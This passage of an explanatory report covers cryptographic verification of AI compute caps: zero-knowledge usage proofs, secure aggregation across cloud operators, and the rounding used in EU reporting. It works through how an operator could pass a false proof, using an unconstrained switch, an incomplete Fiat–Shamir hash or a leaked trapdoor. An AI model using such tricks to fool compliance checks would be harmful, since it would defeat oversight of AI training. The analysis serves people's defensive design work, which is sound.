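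A proof also doesn't show where the work happened. Song points out that the proofs in *FlashProve-Next* show that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU ran it. B could produce that record on unregistered chips, although taps on the registered cluster's cables would make this harder for a training run.

B could also train a model in secret, commit to the result as its "starting weights" and declare only a short run. Every step of that run would be provable, but the FLOP total would leave out the secret training. The obvious remedy is to generate the starting weights from a public random number and prove that too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this kind of check as a possible upgrade that still needs work.

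Overstating work can be as useful to a cheat as hiding it. Suppose B declares 4×10^25 FLOP of inference and proves it with a system that tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. B could skip almost 2×10^25 FLOP of that inference and use the freed chip time for a hidden training run of nearly twice the European threshold, and the declared total would still match what the meters recorded.

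## How reliable are the proof systems?

The estimates so far assume that nobody can prove a false statement. Allen and colleagues note that a certificate is hard to forge "under standard cryptographic assumptions", and the software also has to implement the mathematics correctly. If those assumptions are wrong or the software has a bug, a false proof can pass every check the verifier runs.

### Equations that leave something out

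A proof covers only the equations that express the program, which together are called a circuit. The prover can therefore break any rule that the equations leave out.

Take the rule that counts a chip at full speed when its closing count is missing. A developer could write it with a switch m, which should be 1 if the count is missing and 0 otherwise:

usage = m × full speed + (1 − m) × measured usage

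Suppose a chip can do at most 12 units of work in a period. Three chips did 3, 5 and 10 units, so their total is 18, and the cap is 15. If no equation forces m to be 0 or 1, the operator can set it to −3 for the third chip. That chip's usage becomes 12 × (−3) + 10 × (1 − (−3)) = −36 + 40 = 4, the total drops to 12, and the operator can produce a proof of staying under the cap that passes verification. Adding the equation m × (m − 1) = 0 prevents this. Ordinary testing could easily miss the omission, because an honest operator's proofs pass with or without that equation.

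Cryptographers call such a circuit under-constrained. In *SoK*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) collected 141 flaws in proof software from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and several projects' bug trackers, covering 2018 to 2024. They list under-constrained circuits among the most pressing problems, along with ordinary programming errors and mistakes in the proof systems themselves. They partly blame circuit languages that lack basic features such as data types. Even to show that X is not zero, the prover must supply a second number H so that the circuit can check that X × H = 1. Developers use such hints to save equations, but a hint that no equation checks leaves the circuit under-constrained.

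The 141 flaws don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the auditors missed or how much sound software exists.

With a zkVM, operator B's developers would write the check as an ordinary program, where a yes-or-no variable can't be −3. But the zkVM has its own circuit for every processor instruction, and a missing equation in one of those circuits could affect any program that uses the instruction. Both SP1 and RISC Zero needed fixes in 2025 for flaws that could have let a prover prove false statements.

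### Challenges that the prover can predict

To make a Bulletproofs range proof without a live verifier, an operator computes the random numbers y and z by hashing its commitments to the lists a and b. This is safe only if the hash covers everything the operator could otherwise change afterwards.

If a developer leaves the commitment to b out of the hash, the operator can compute y and z first and then choose b based on them. In the earlier cheat, with bits 1, −1, 0 and 0, the two sides of the equation came to −198 and −204 for y = 3 and z = 2. Changing the first entry of b from 0 to 6 makes both sides −204, so the false proof passes.

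Chaliasos and colleagues trace a well-known family of errors, nicknamed "Frozen Heart", to incomplete descriptions in the papers that introduced the proof systems, so programmers who followed the papers faithfully wrote insecure software. A similar omission in a blockchain's hidden-amount transfers, which developers fixed in 2025, could have let a forger create coins.

Hashing everything isn't always enough. In 2025, cryptographers showed that in one family of proof systems, a prover who writes the program can have it compute the same hash that picks the challenges, and can then prove a wrong answer even though the program gives correct answers when anyone runs it. The verifier should therefore insist on a simple program that both sides have read, not one that the operator wrote alone.

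### Secrets that someone must delete

Some proof systems start with a setup that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers, known as the trapdoor, can forge proofs. Groth16, which SP1 uses for its final wrapper, needs a separate setup for each circuit, while other systems reuse one setup for many circuits.

The usual remedy is a ceremony in which many people each contribute randomness, so that a forger would need everyone's share. A verifier that takes part and deletes its own share doesn't have to trust the others. Rival states could each contribute, though they would have to repeat the ceremony whenever the wrapper's circuit changed.

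Hash-based proofs have no trapdoor. Bulletproofs needs no ceremony either, as long as nobody knows the exponent that connects g and h.

### A conjecture behind the security level

Many hash-based systems encode the prover's data as long tables, and the verifier opens random positions to check that each table is close to a genuine polynomial. If the tables are four times as long as the data, mathematicians have proved that each opening cuts a cheating prover's chance of passing roughly in half. A conjecture held that each opening cuts it to a quarter. Reducing the chance to one in 2^100 takes about 100 openings under the proved figure but only 50 under the conjectured one, so many designers relied on the conjecture.

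In late 2025, several groups disproved the strongest form of this conjecture. Their counterexamples didn't provide a practical way to forge proofs, and designers can compensate by opening more positions, which makes proofs larger. B sends only one proof a quarter and can easily handle the extra size, so a metering agreement should require the proved security level rather than the conjectured one.

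### What has to stay hard

| Part | The problem that must stay hard | Would a large quantum computer solve it? | What an operator could do if it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs | Discrete logarithms | Yes | Claim a false total |
| Groth16 wrapper | Related problems on special elliptic curves | Yes | Forge the final proof |
| Hash-based proofs | Attacking the hash function, for example by finding collisions | No known practical way | Forge the proof |
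| P-256, P-384 and Ed25519 signatures | Discrete logarithms | Yes | Invent readings |
| RSA signatures | Factoring large numbers | Yes | Invent readings |
| ML-DSA signatures | Problems about structured lattices | No known practical way | Invent readings |
| Hash-based signatures | Attacking the hash function | No known practical way | Invent readings |

A hash-based proof doesn't help if the chips sign with P-256 and that curve is broken. The register lists each chip's public key, and an operator that can solve discrete logarithms on that curve can compute the private key from the public key without touching the chip. The operator can then sign any readings it likes, and its proof will correctly show that the signatures are valid.

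Breaking a Pedersen commitment would let the operator claim a false total, but it would not reveal the hidden one. This suits usage logs because soundness has to hold only until the verifier accepts the proof, provided the verifier keeps its own dated copy, while operators may want their readings hidden for decades. Other commitments bind permanently but rely on a hard problem for secrecy, so a quantum computer in 2040 could expose readings from 2027. No commitment can guarantee both binding and secrecy against unlimited computing power.

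### The discoveries of late 2026

On November 30, Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematics behind the main replacements for today's public-key cryptography. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company's unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, although the company saw no real-world risk to current security.

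A panel of outside cryptographers agreed that Anthropic's quantum attack is still far from breaking the US lattice standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, and that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break their smallest versions (CIRG, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). The panel expects the attack to improve. It also mentions separate attacks for ordinary computers that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

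The lattice results matter for metering only if chips sign with ML-DSA, because neither design uses lattices for its commitments or proofs. The panel recommends the highest security level that an application can support, but ML-DSA signatures at the top level are slow to prove.

A separate, unpublished finding matters more. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA and two other agencies also said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and unrelated to the lattice work, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin,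 2026). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, but they didn't name the affected algorithms.

The best public clue to the proof systems' reliability is the NSA's list of algorithms that organisations should look for in their systems. The list includes pairing-based cryptography, which Groth16 uses, and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, such as the one Ed25519 uses. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits.

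Google's response fits Valsorda's reading better. Starting March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys held by the authorities that issue website certificates, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). The NSA's older guidance alone wouldn't explain such a short deadline. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin also thinks that some elliptic curves are no longer strong enough, and he notes that the NSA still accepts RSA. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the finding, advises people to assume that it affects both RSA and elliptic curves, according to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

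### What the warning changes for metering

A manufacturer designing a meter now should avoid P-256, even though its signatures take less compute to prove than P-384 signatures. The H100's P-384 identity key was an inconvenience but is therefore now an advantage. Hash-based signatures of the kind proposed for Ethereum are better still, because they avoid both curves and lattices and take little compute to prove.

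Signed commitments commonly use 256-bit curves too, so an operator with the unpublished attack might be able to claim false totals. Moving to P-384 would not change the design, but the range proof would grow to about 1 KB. A large quantum computer would still break P-384, as it would any elliptic curve.

SP1 is a harder case because it hides the readings only through its Groth16 wrapper. If the wrapper's elliptic curve is broken, old readings stay hidden, but the verifier can't rely on new proofs. B could switch to ProveKit, which hides its inputs without relying on elliptic curves, or wait for SP1 to replace its wrapper with VEIL.

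British officials expect that criminals won't be able to use the discovery, which they say will remain "the domain of national security". That is reassuring when a company reports to its own regulator, but much less so for a treaty between rival states, where the operator could be a government with the resources to run such an attack.

The operator is also at risk if it sends readings over a link protected by a weakened curve, because an eavesdropper could record the traffic now and decrypt it later, no matter how well the commitments hide the readings.

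Newer mathematics isn't necessarily safer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers used a Claude model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Poseidon and other hash functions designed for proofs are also much newer than SHA-256. SHA-256 now takes so little compute to prove that B has less reason to use these newer functions.

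### Machine-checked verifiers and audits

Developers can rule out some of these failures with a proof checker, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof about the software. They could try to prove that a circuit's equations allow only the values the rule permits, which would have exposed the switch set to −3. They could also prove that any statement a verifier accepts is true unless someone has solved a specific hard problem. To catch an error like Frozen Heart, the theorem has to cover the version that computes its challenges by hashing. Even these theorems usually treat the hash as a perfectly random function, so they could miss the 2025 trap.

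People have checked parts of systems this way, including VEIL's main theorems and pieces of FlashProve-Next. The signed-commitment design would be easier to check in full, because its verifier only multiplies commitments and checks signatures and one short range proof.

A proof checker can't show that discrete logarithms are hard to compute or that the parties wrote down the right statement. If the statement leaves out the requirement to count every chip on the register, the checker will still confirm that the software correctly enforces the incomplete rule. The checker also doesn't cover the chip's counter or signing key.

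Auditors can check the statement itself, and they have found serious flaws, including the one in SP1. But an audit covers one version of software that changes often. Rival parties could each write their own verifier and require both to accept, which would catch most mistakes made by only one team. It might not catch an error in the paper that both teams worked from, as Frozen Heart showed. B could also prove the same claim in two unrelated systems, so that cheating would require a flaw in each. This might double the cost, which is small, and both proofs would still depend on the same chip signatures.

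B also needs to keep its signed readings, even though recursion would let it delete them. If an auditor finds a serious flaw in 2028, the verifier can't tell whether B exploited it in 2027, because the earlier proofs hide the numbers. Zcash, a cryptocurrency with hidden payments, had this problem after its developers fixed a counterfeiting flaw in 2018. They saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but couldn't be certain. If B still has the readings under its published Merkle root, it can prove the old total again with the corrected software.

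## How can several operators add up their usage without showing it to each other?

Each proof so far covers a single operator, so A, B and C can all pass even though their combined usage exceeds the cap. In units of 10^24 FLOP, they used 31, 62 and 16, a total of 109 against a cap of 100. A developer could therefore split one project among the three without being noticed.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up a payment so that banks don't report it. They think cloud providers could detect it, on five assumptions:

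- Fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run.
- Providers can record each job's operations, bandwidth and internet traffic.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want their model within about 18 months.

A provider flags any job that exceeds a limit on operations, speed or bandwidth between servers. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. For each customer, someone adds up the flagged jobs that ran one after another, plus simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data, and calls for an inspection if the total is too high. Seferis and Fist concede that the method fails in one case, when the separate parts of a training run exchange almost no data.

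Seferis and Fist did not test these arguments on real jobs. They think the failure case is unlikely, but the experiments they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and used only 32 GPUs. The method would also flag companies that only run popular chatbots, but Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training.

Seferis and Fist would use customer identifiers instead of names, but whoever added up the usage would still see how much each customer used at each provider. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, could replace the reporting step by letting the providers compute the totals without anyone collecting the individual figures.

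### Splitting each figure into pieces

The simplest protocol extends the earlier secret-sharing example, in which A split its 31 into 412, 877 and 742. Every operator splits its figure into three pieces, keeps one and sends the other two, encrypted, to the other operators. Three digits are still enough for the sums, because all 35,000 chips running at full capacity would do only 272 units in a quarter.

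| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Adds up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 31 | 412 | 877 | 742 | 2,031 |
| B's 62 | 305 | 118 | 639 | 1,062 |
| C's 16 | 950 | 271 | 795 | 2,016 |
| Last three digits of each column | 667 | 266 | 176 | 1,109 |

The operators then publish the bottom row. It adds up to 1,109, which leaves 109. As far as B can tell, A and C could have used any two amounts that add up to 47.

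This takes two rounds of messages and, with 8-byte numbers, about 64 bytes per operator plus encryption overhead. But if one operator drops out before publishing its sum, the others can't recover the total. The last operator to publish can also falsify the total. C could wait for A and B to publish 667 and 266, work out that the true total is 109, and publish 156 instead of 176. Everyone else would then see a total of 89.

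### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol designed for phones, which often go offline and can't easily contact each other. A central server relays the messages and computes the sum. In metering, the verifier could run that server.

Each pair of operators agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its usage figure and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 500, A and C on 230, and B and C on 640. If the first operator named in each pair adds, A's figure rises by 730, B's rises by 140 and C's falls by 870. These changes sum to zero, so the altered figures still add up to the true total. Some designs for private electricity metering use the same method.

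| Operator | Calculation | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 + 500 + 230 | 761 |
| B | 62 − 500 + 640 | 202 |
| C | 16 − 230 − 640 = −854 | 146 |

C sends 146 because −854 and 146 differ by 1,000. The masks cancel in the sum, which is again 1,109.

If C disconnects before sending its figure, the server has 761 + 202 = 963, which still contains the two masks that A and B share with C. To allow for this, each operator splits its masking key into n pieces at the start, using Shamir's secret sharing, so that any t of them recover the key. A and B can then help the server rebuild C's masks, 230 and 640, and subtract them. That leaves 93, the sum of 31 and 62.

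But if C's message was only late, the server now knows C's masks and can remove them from 146 to get 16. Each operator therefore adds another random mask of its own and splits that into pieces too. For any one operator, the others will help remove either the paired masks or the operator's own mask, but never both. A dishonest server could still get both by telling A that C had dropped out and telling B that it hadn't. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by having the participants sign the list of those still present. The basic protocol takes four rounds, and this check adds a fifth.

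Tolerating dropouts is risky in metering because an operator could drop out to make the group look compliant. Without C, for example, the total is 93, which is under the cap. The verifier should count a missing operator at full capacity, just as it should for a missing reading. That would add 39 for C and bring the total to 132.

Three operators with one number each would each exchange about 550 bytes, according to the formula from Bonawitz and colleagues. Their 2017 prototype needed only about 13 seconds per participant even when 500 participants each submitted 100,000 numbers over connections between distant data centres.

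Collusion is a bigger constraint with only three operators. If any two can rebuild a key, the protocol tolerates one dropout, and a dishonest server can't learn individual figures by itself. If rebuilding a key takes all three, individual figures also stay hidden from a dishonest server colluding with one operator, but the protocol fails if anyone drops out.

The masks stay secret only if the method the operators use to agree on them is secure. The prototype used the P-256 elliptic curve, which the recent NSA warning has put in doubt. Someone who recorded the messages and later broke the curve could compute the masks and read everyone's usage. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) analyses schemes that keep each user's data secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, and even if the server colludes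 with up to a set number of users. These schemes assume the users already have private channels for exchanging keys. Phones don't have such channels, but three operators that need a few random numbers each quarter could send them by courier.

### Adding numbers while they are encrypted

With additively homomorphic encryption, anyone can combine encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum without decrypting them. In the threshold version, several parties each hold part of the decryption key, and an agreed number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything.

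A, B and C would encrypt 31, 62 and 16, and the verifier would combine the three encrypted numbers into one. Each key holder would apply its part of the key to the combined number, and the result would be the total, 109. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of joint decryption as taking a single round. In Paillier's scheme, a common choice, an encrypted number is about 770 bytes, so each operator would send and receive about 2 KB.

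The operators can submit their encrypted figures at different times, and the figures can be stored until the end of the quarter. But if enough key holders cooperate, they can decrypt A's figure by itself as easily as the total. The verifier also keeps the encrypted figures. Paillier, like RSA, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so anyone who learned to factor them could read the old figures.

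### Prio's proofs about hidden pieces

None of these protocols stops an operator from entering a nonsensical number. Because the sums wrap around, C could enter 990, which acts as −10, and everyone would read the total as 83.

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes how many participants can use a few servers to add up their numbers without revealing them to each other. Each participant splits its number among the servers, which add up the pieces they hold and publish their sums. Each participant also sends the servers a proof, itself split into pieces, that its number lies in the permitted range.

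Suppose B's count takes 58 binary digits. B splits every digit into pieces for the servers and has to prove that each digit is 0 or 1, which is true if digit × (digit − 1) = 0. The servers can add pieces on their own, but they have to communicate to multiply two hidden numbers. So B does the 58 multiplications itself and encodes them in polynomials. At positions 1 to 58, the polynomial f gives the left-hand factors and g gives the right-hand ones. B sends the servers pieces of the product, h = f × g. The servers can work out their pieces of f and g from their pieces of the digits. They pick a random point r and check that f(r) × g(r) = h(r). If B lied about any of the products, h is not f × g, and the check passes with a probability of about 2^-121 when the arithmetic uses 128-bit numbers.

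That check contains one multiplication of hidden numbers. The servers do it with three numbers that B supplies in pieces: a random a, a random b, and their product c. Suppose the hidden numbers are 3 and 5, and B chose a = 20, b = 7 and c = 140. The servers reveal 3 − 20 = −17 and 5 − 7 = −2, which gives nothing away because a and b are random. Then

3 × 5 = 140 + (−17) × 7 + (−2) × 20 + (−17) × (−2) = 15

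Every term is either a public number or a hidden number multiplied by a public one, so each server can compute its piece of the answer alone. If B supplies a wrong value for c, the check at r will almost certainly fail.

B would send about 3 KB to each server, and the servers would exchange a few hundred bytes per submission. In a test with five servers around the world, Prio handled submissions 5.7 times more slowly than a system with no privacy, while a system using conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower than that same baseline.

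Prio keeps the figures private as long as one server is honest, but the total is correct only if all the servers are honest. A verifier of a compute cap would prefer the opposite, because if it runs one server and a body friendly to the operators runs the other, that body can publish a false sum. Prio also can't detect a false number within the permitted range. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a car that misreports its speed.

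### Where the standards stand

Engineers have spent years working to standardize Prio for the internet, in two documents. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography, including an updated version of Prio called Prio3. It was at its 22nd draft in August 2026 and is to be an informational document from the IETF's research counterpart. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies the messages that participants exchange with exactly two servers, and is meant to become a full standard. It reached its 20th draft in October 2026, and its working group still lists it as needing a revision and waiting for another document. The group had planned to submit it for approval in December 2023.

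A metering scheme could use either draft now, but would have to update its software as the text changes.

| Protocol for three operators | Rounds | Data per operator | Who would have to collude to read B's figure from the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | 2 | 64 bytes | A and C |
| Paired masks, any two operators can rebuild a key | 4 or 5 | 550 bytes | A dishonest server and one operator |
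| Paired masks, rebuilding takes all three | 4 or 5 | 550 bytes | A dishonest server and two operators |
| Threshold encryption | 2, after a key set-up | 2 KB | Enough key holders |
| Prio with two servers | 1, then messages between the servers | 6 KB | Both servers |

Except for paired masks, the data figures are rough estimates that leave out signatures. All of the amounts are trivial, so operators can choose a method based on whom they trust.

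### Three is a small group

Once the total of 109 is public, A and C can together subtract their own figures, 31 and 16, to get B's figure of 62. No protocol can prevent this, because they need only the total and numbers they already had. Barnes and colleagues warn about the extreme case, where the sum includes only one measurement and is therefore equal to it. They note that secure computation limits what the parties learn while computing, but not what they can infer from the result.

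Even without C's help, A can subtract its own 31 from the total and find that B and C used 78 between them. If A knows that C has 5,000 chips, it also knows that C can't have used more than 39. B must then have used between 39 and 78, so its chips ran at between 25% and 50% of peak.

Treating each of the 35,000 chips as a participant doesn't help, because A and C know the readings of all their own chips. More operators would help, but Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training. The draft standard lets whoever sets up a measurement require a minimum number of reports (Wang and Patton, 2026, *In-Band Task Provisioning for DAP*). This minimum protects phone users, but here it can't do much unless it counts operators instead of chips.

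Changing the participants between runs can also reveal an operator's usage. If A and B ran the protocol without C and then ran it again with C for the same quarter, the difference between the totals would be C's usage. The agreement should therefore fix the participants in advance and allow only one run per quarter.

To limit what the total reveals, it can be given only to the verifier. With paired masks, the operators never see it. They can also add noise to the total, which makes it less accurate, or never compute it in readable form.

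### Revealing only whether the total is over the cap

In a secure comparison, the parties learn only whether one hidden number is larger than another. Here the hidden number would be the operators' total, and the cap is public.

Each operator writes its usage in binary and splits every digit into pieces. The parties add the hidden numbers digit by digit, as in long addition, and each carry requires one multiplication of hidden values. They multiply these values as in Prio, except that the parties have to generate a, b and c together beforehand because no single operator can safely supply them. Generating them is usually most of the work.

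They now hold pieces of the total's digits and compare them with the cap's digits, starting from the smallest. A hidden value called "over" starts at 0 and changes at each digit:

- If the cap's digit is 1, "over" stays 1 only if the total's digit is also 1.
- If the cap's digit is 0, "over" becomes 1 if the total's digit is 1, and otherwise doesn't change.

The total of 109 is 1101101 in binary, and the cap of 100 is 1100100. The last digits are 1 and 0, so "over" becomes 1, and none of the remaining digits changes it back to 0. The parties reveal only this final value.

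With 64-digit numbers, this takes about 190 multiplications. If each carry has to wait for the previous one, the parties need about 66 rounds of messages, which take roughly ten seconds between continents, not counting the preparation.

A and C now learn much less about B. Their own figures add up to 47, so from an "over" verdict they can infer only that B used more than 53. But if they could rerun the protocol with made-up inputs, they could halve the range of possible values for B each time, as a verifier could by changing the cap, and find B's 62 in about eight runs. To prevent this, the rules have to fix the operators' inputs as well as the cap.

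The single answer is also less useful to the verifier, because it shows whether the group is over the cap, but not by how much or which operator to ask about it.

### Tying the inputs to the chips

Signed readings can stop an operator from entering a false number. In the signed-commitment design, the verifier multiplies the sealed readings from each operator's chips to get a commitment to that operator's total, then multiplies the commitments for A, B and C to get a commitment to the joint total.

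The operators then run a secure sum twice, once for their usage and once for the random numbers that seal it. The verifier receives 109 and a combined random number R, and checks that g^109 × h^R equals the joint commitment. If C entered 6 instead of 16, the total would be 99 and the check would fail unless C could solve a discrete logarithm.

C could still spoil the result without anyone knowing who did it. To prevent this, each operator can publish a commitment to every piece it hands out. Anyone can then check that an operator's pieces add up to its signed total, and that each published column sum matches the pieces in that column. These checks would also catch C publishing 156 instead of 176. With commitments, the pieces have to wrap around at the order of the group used for the commitments, around 10^77, instead of at 1,000.

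If the chips sign plain readings, each operator can adapt the earlier zero-knowledge proof to show that a commitment contains the operator's true total, rather than that the total is under the cap. The rest works the same way. A secure comparison also needs proofs that the binary digits match the commitment.

### Adding up by customer or by model

The total of 109 covers everything the three operators did. It could come from a thousand unrelated customers, or it could include one whose usage crosses a legal threshold. For example, a developer that used 4 units at A, 5 at B and 3 at C, all on one model, would have used 12 in total. That is over the European threshold of 10, even though the developer was under it at each operator.

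To find such customers, the operators need to match their customer lists without showing them to each other. Hashing the names wouldn't hide them, because there are so few AI companies that an operator could hash every name and look for matches.

In a safer method, each operator in turn raises the hashed identifier to its own secret exponent, and the order doesn't affect the final result. In the toy group from earlier, suppose the developer's identifier hashes to 4, and the secret exponents are 2 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C. The entry in A's list passes through A, B and C, becoming 16, then 30, then 86. The entry in C's list passes through C, B and A, becoming 61, then 34, then 86. The final values match, and no operator can compute them alone.

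Each entry would also carry the customer's usage, split into pieces. The operators would add up the pieces for matching entries and run a secure comparison against the threshold. They would then undo their exponents only for customers above the threshold. Anyone who sees the finished lists would still learn how many customers the operators share, although the operators could partly hide this by adding dummy entries with no usage. The method also relies on discrete logarithms, so the operators should avoid the 256-bit curves whose security is now in doubt.

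Signed readings are weaker evidence here, because a chip has no information about who is renting it. B's total has to match its chips' signed readings, but B decides how to divide that total among its customers. It could move 5 units from one customer to another without changing any signed number. Customers could countersign their own figures, but that wouldn't help if a customer colluded with its provider. Including the customer's identifier in each signed reading would at least fix who the usage is assigned to before anyone knew the totals.

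The matching also depends on how customers are identified. Seferis and Fist assume that providers verify their customers' identities, but a corporate group can contain many legal entities, so somebody has to keep a list of which entities belong to which group. A developer with its own data centres would have to take part as an operator, or the sum would leave out its chips.

Even a correct total for each customer doesn't show how much compute went into each model. The developer might have used its 12 units on three small models, which the European threshold wouldn't cover. Finding the total for each model would require either receipts that follow each model, like those Petrie and colleagues propose, or an inspection.

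### Who has computed this way in practice?

Competitors and government agencies have used such protocols for other purposes. In 2008, about 1,200 Danish sugar-beet farmers traded production rights in an auction that kept their bids secret. They split the bids among three servers, run by the sugar company, the farmers' association and a research project. By 2017, more than 100 employers in Boston had contributed pay data on about 167,000 employees to a joint study of wage gaps, without showing their payrolls to anyone. Researchers in Estonia linked about 10 million tax records with 600,000 education records in secret-shared form to study whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate.

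These cases show that organisations that have reason to distrust one another will take part, at about the scale that metering needs. But nobody checked the inputs against a signed source. A farmer who entered a false bid mostly hurt himself, whereas an operator over a cap would gain by entering a false figure.

Wagh and colleagues report an audit in which four outside researchers analysed more than 80 million data points from LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion without seeing the raw data. Each platform answered questions about its own system, so the audit didn't add up data across competitors. Wagh and colleagues also combined health data from 1,000 participants in a separate experiment, using three-way secret sharing across 50 servers.

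The closest work on data centres, *Adaptive Federated Learning to Optimize Integrated Flows in Cyber-Physical Data Centers* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025), is a simulation in which data centres plan their energy use together while keeping operating data private through secret sharing and homomorphic encryption. It also checks the shared data for tampering, but detects false data only above a set tolerance. Under a cap, an operator could exploit such a tolerance every quarter, so the exact check against signed commitments is a better fit.

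## What do coarse ranges and added noise hide?

The remaining option is for an operator to publish a rounded usage figure, a range, or a figure with random noise added. European regulators already use rounding and ranges.

### Rounded figures in European reporting

The European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a form on which a developer records how it trained each model. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, can see the most precise version of this record.

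| Recorded for each model | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures, such as 2.4×10^25 FLOP | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | Under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6 or over 6 months | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
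| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |

To get the figures, the AI Office has to request them and state a legal basis and purpose. National authorities have to go through the AI Office, and everyone who receives a figure must keep it confidential. The first formal requests date to August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

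The public sees no compute figure and only a very rough measure of the training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives developers three ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens fall in the top range, along with everything larger. The Commission chose broad ranges to protect trade secrets.

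Compute totals reported to the AI Office can be less precise than their two significant figures make them look. The Commission's guidelines, as reproduced by PPC Land, accept an estimate that the developer believes is within 30% of the true value. If a developer reports 2.4×10^25 FLOP, the true total could therefore be between 1.7×10^25 and 3.1×10^25. A developer could also honestly report 8×10^24 for a model that used 1.04×10^25, which is over the European threshold.

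The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* also does not specify whether "order of magnitude" means rounding to the nearest power of ten or rounding down. If B used all of its quarter's 6.2×10^25 FLOP on one model, rounding to the nearest would give 10^26, the American threshold, while rounding down would give 10^25.

A precise energy figure can undo the rounding of compute. Suppose each of B's chips, with its share of the cooling, draws 1 kilowatt. At 40% of peak speed, the chips do 1.44×10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour, so a run of 2.4×10^25 FLOP uses about 17,000 megawatt-hours. A national authority sees that energy figure to two significant figures. Even if its estimate of the chips' efficiency is off by a quarter, it can place the run between 1.8×10^25 and 3.1×10^25 FLOP.

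### What a range reveals about operator B

Suppose each operator reports its quarterly total as a range between powers of ten. B reports 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The verifier already knows from the chip register that B can't have done more than 1.56×10^26 FLOP, so it learns only that B ran at 6% to 64% of peak. The verifier learns more if C reports the same range. C's ceiling is 3.9×10^25 FLOP, so C must have run at 26% of peak or more.

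B can prove that it picked the right range by committing to its exact total and giving two range proofs, one that the total is at least 10^25 and one that it is no more than 10^26. B needs the second proof anyway to show that it is within the cap, which is also the range's upper boundary. If the boundaries were at 5×10^25 and 5×10^26 instead, the reported range would not show whether B had complied.

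Adding coarse ranges also adds their uncertainties. A, B and C would each report 10^25 to 10^26, so their joint total could be anywhere from 3×10^25 to 2.2×10^26, even after allowing for A's and C's ceilings. The verifier couldn't tell that together they had exceeded the cap. Reporting two significant figures each would let the verifier detect this, but would also reveal each operator's usage to that precision.

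Repeated reports are the bigger problem, because a series of them can reveal much more than any one report. Suppose B reports the range of its running total every day. It does 6.9×10^23 FLOP a day, so the range changes from "under 10^25" to "over 10^25" on day 15. The verifier now knows that B did less than 10^25 FLOP in 14 days and more than that in 15, so B's daily average must be between 6.7×10^23 and 7.1×10^23 FLOP, or 39% to 41% of peak. If B keeps up that pace, its quarterly total will be between 6.0×10^25 and 6.4×10^25 FLOP. Yes/no answers about a changing cap have the same problem, since each answer reveals little but the series reveals much more.

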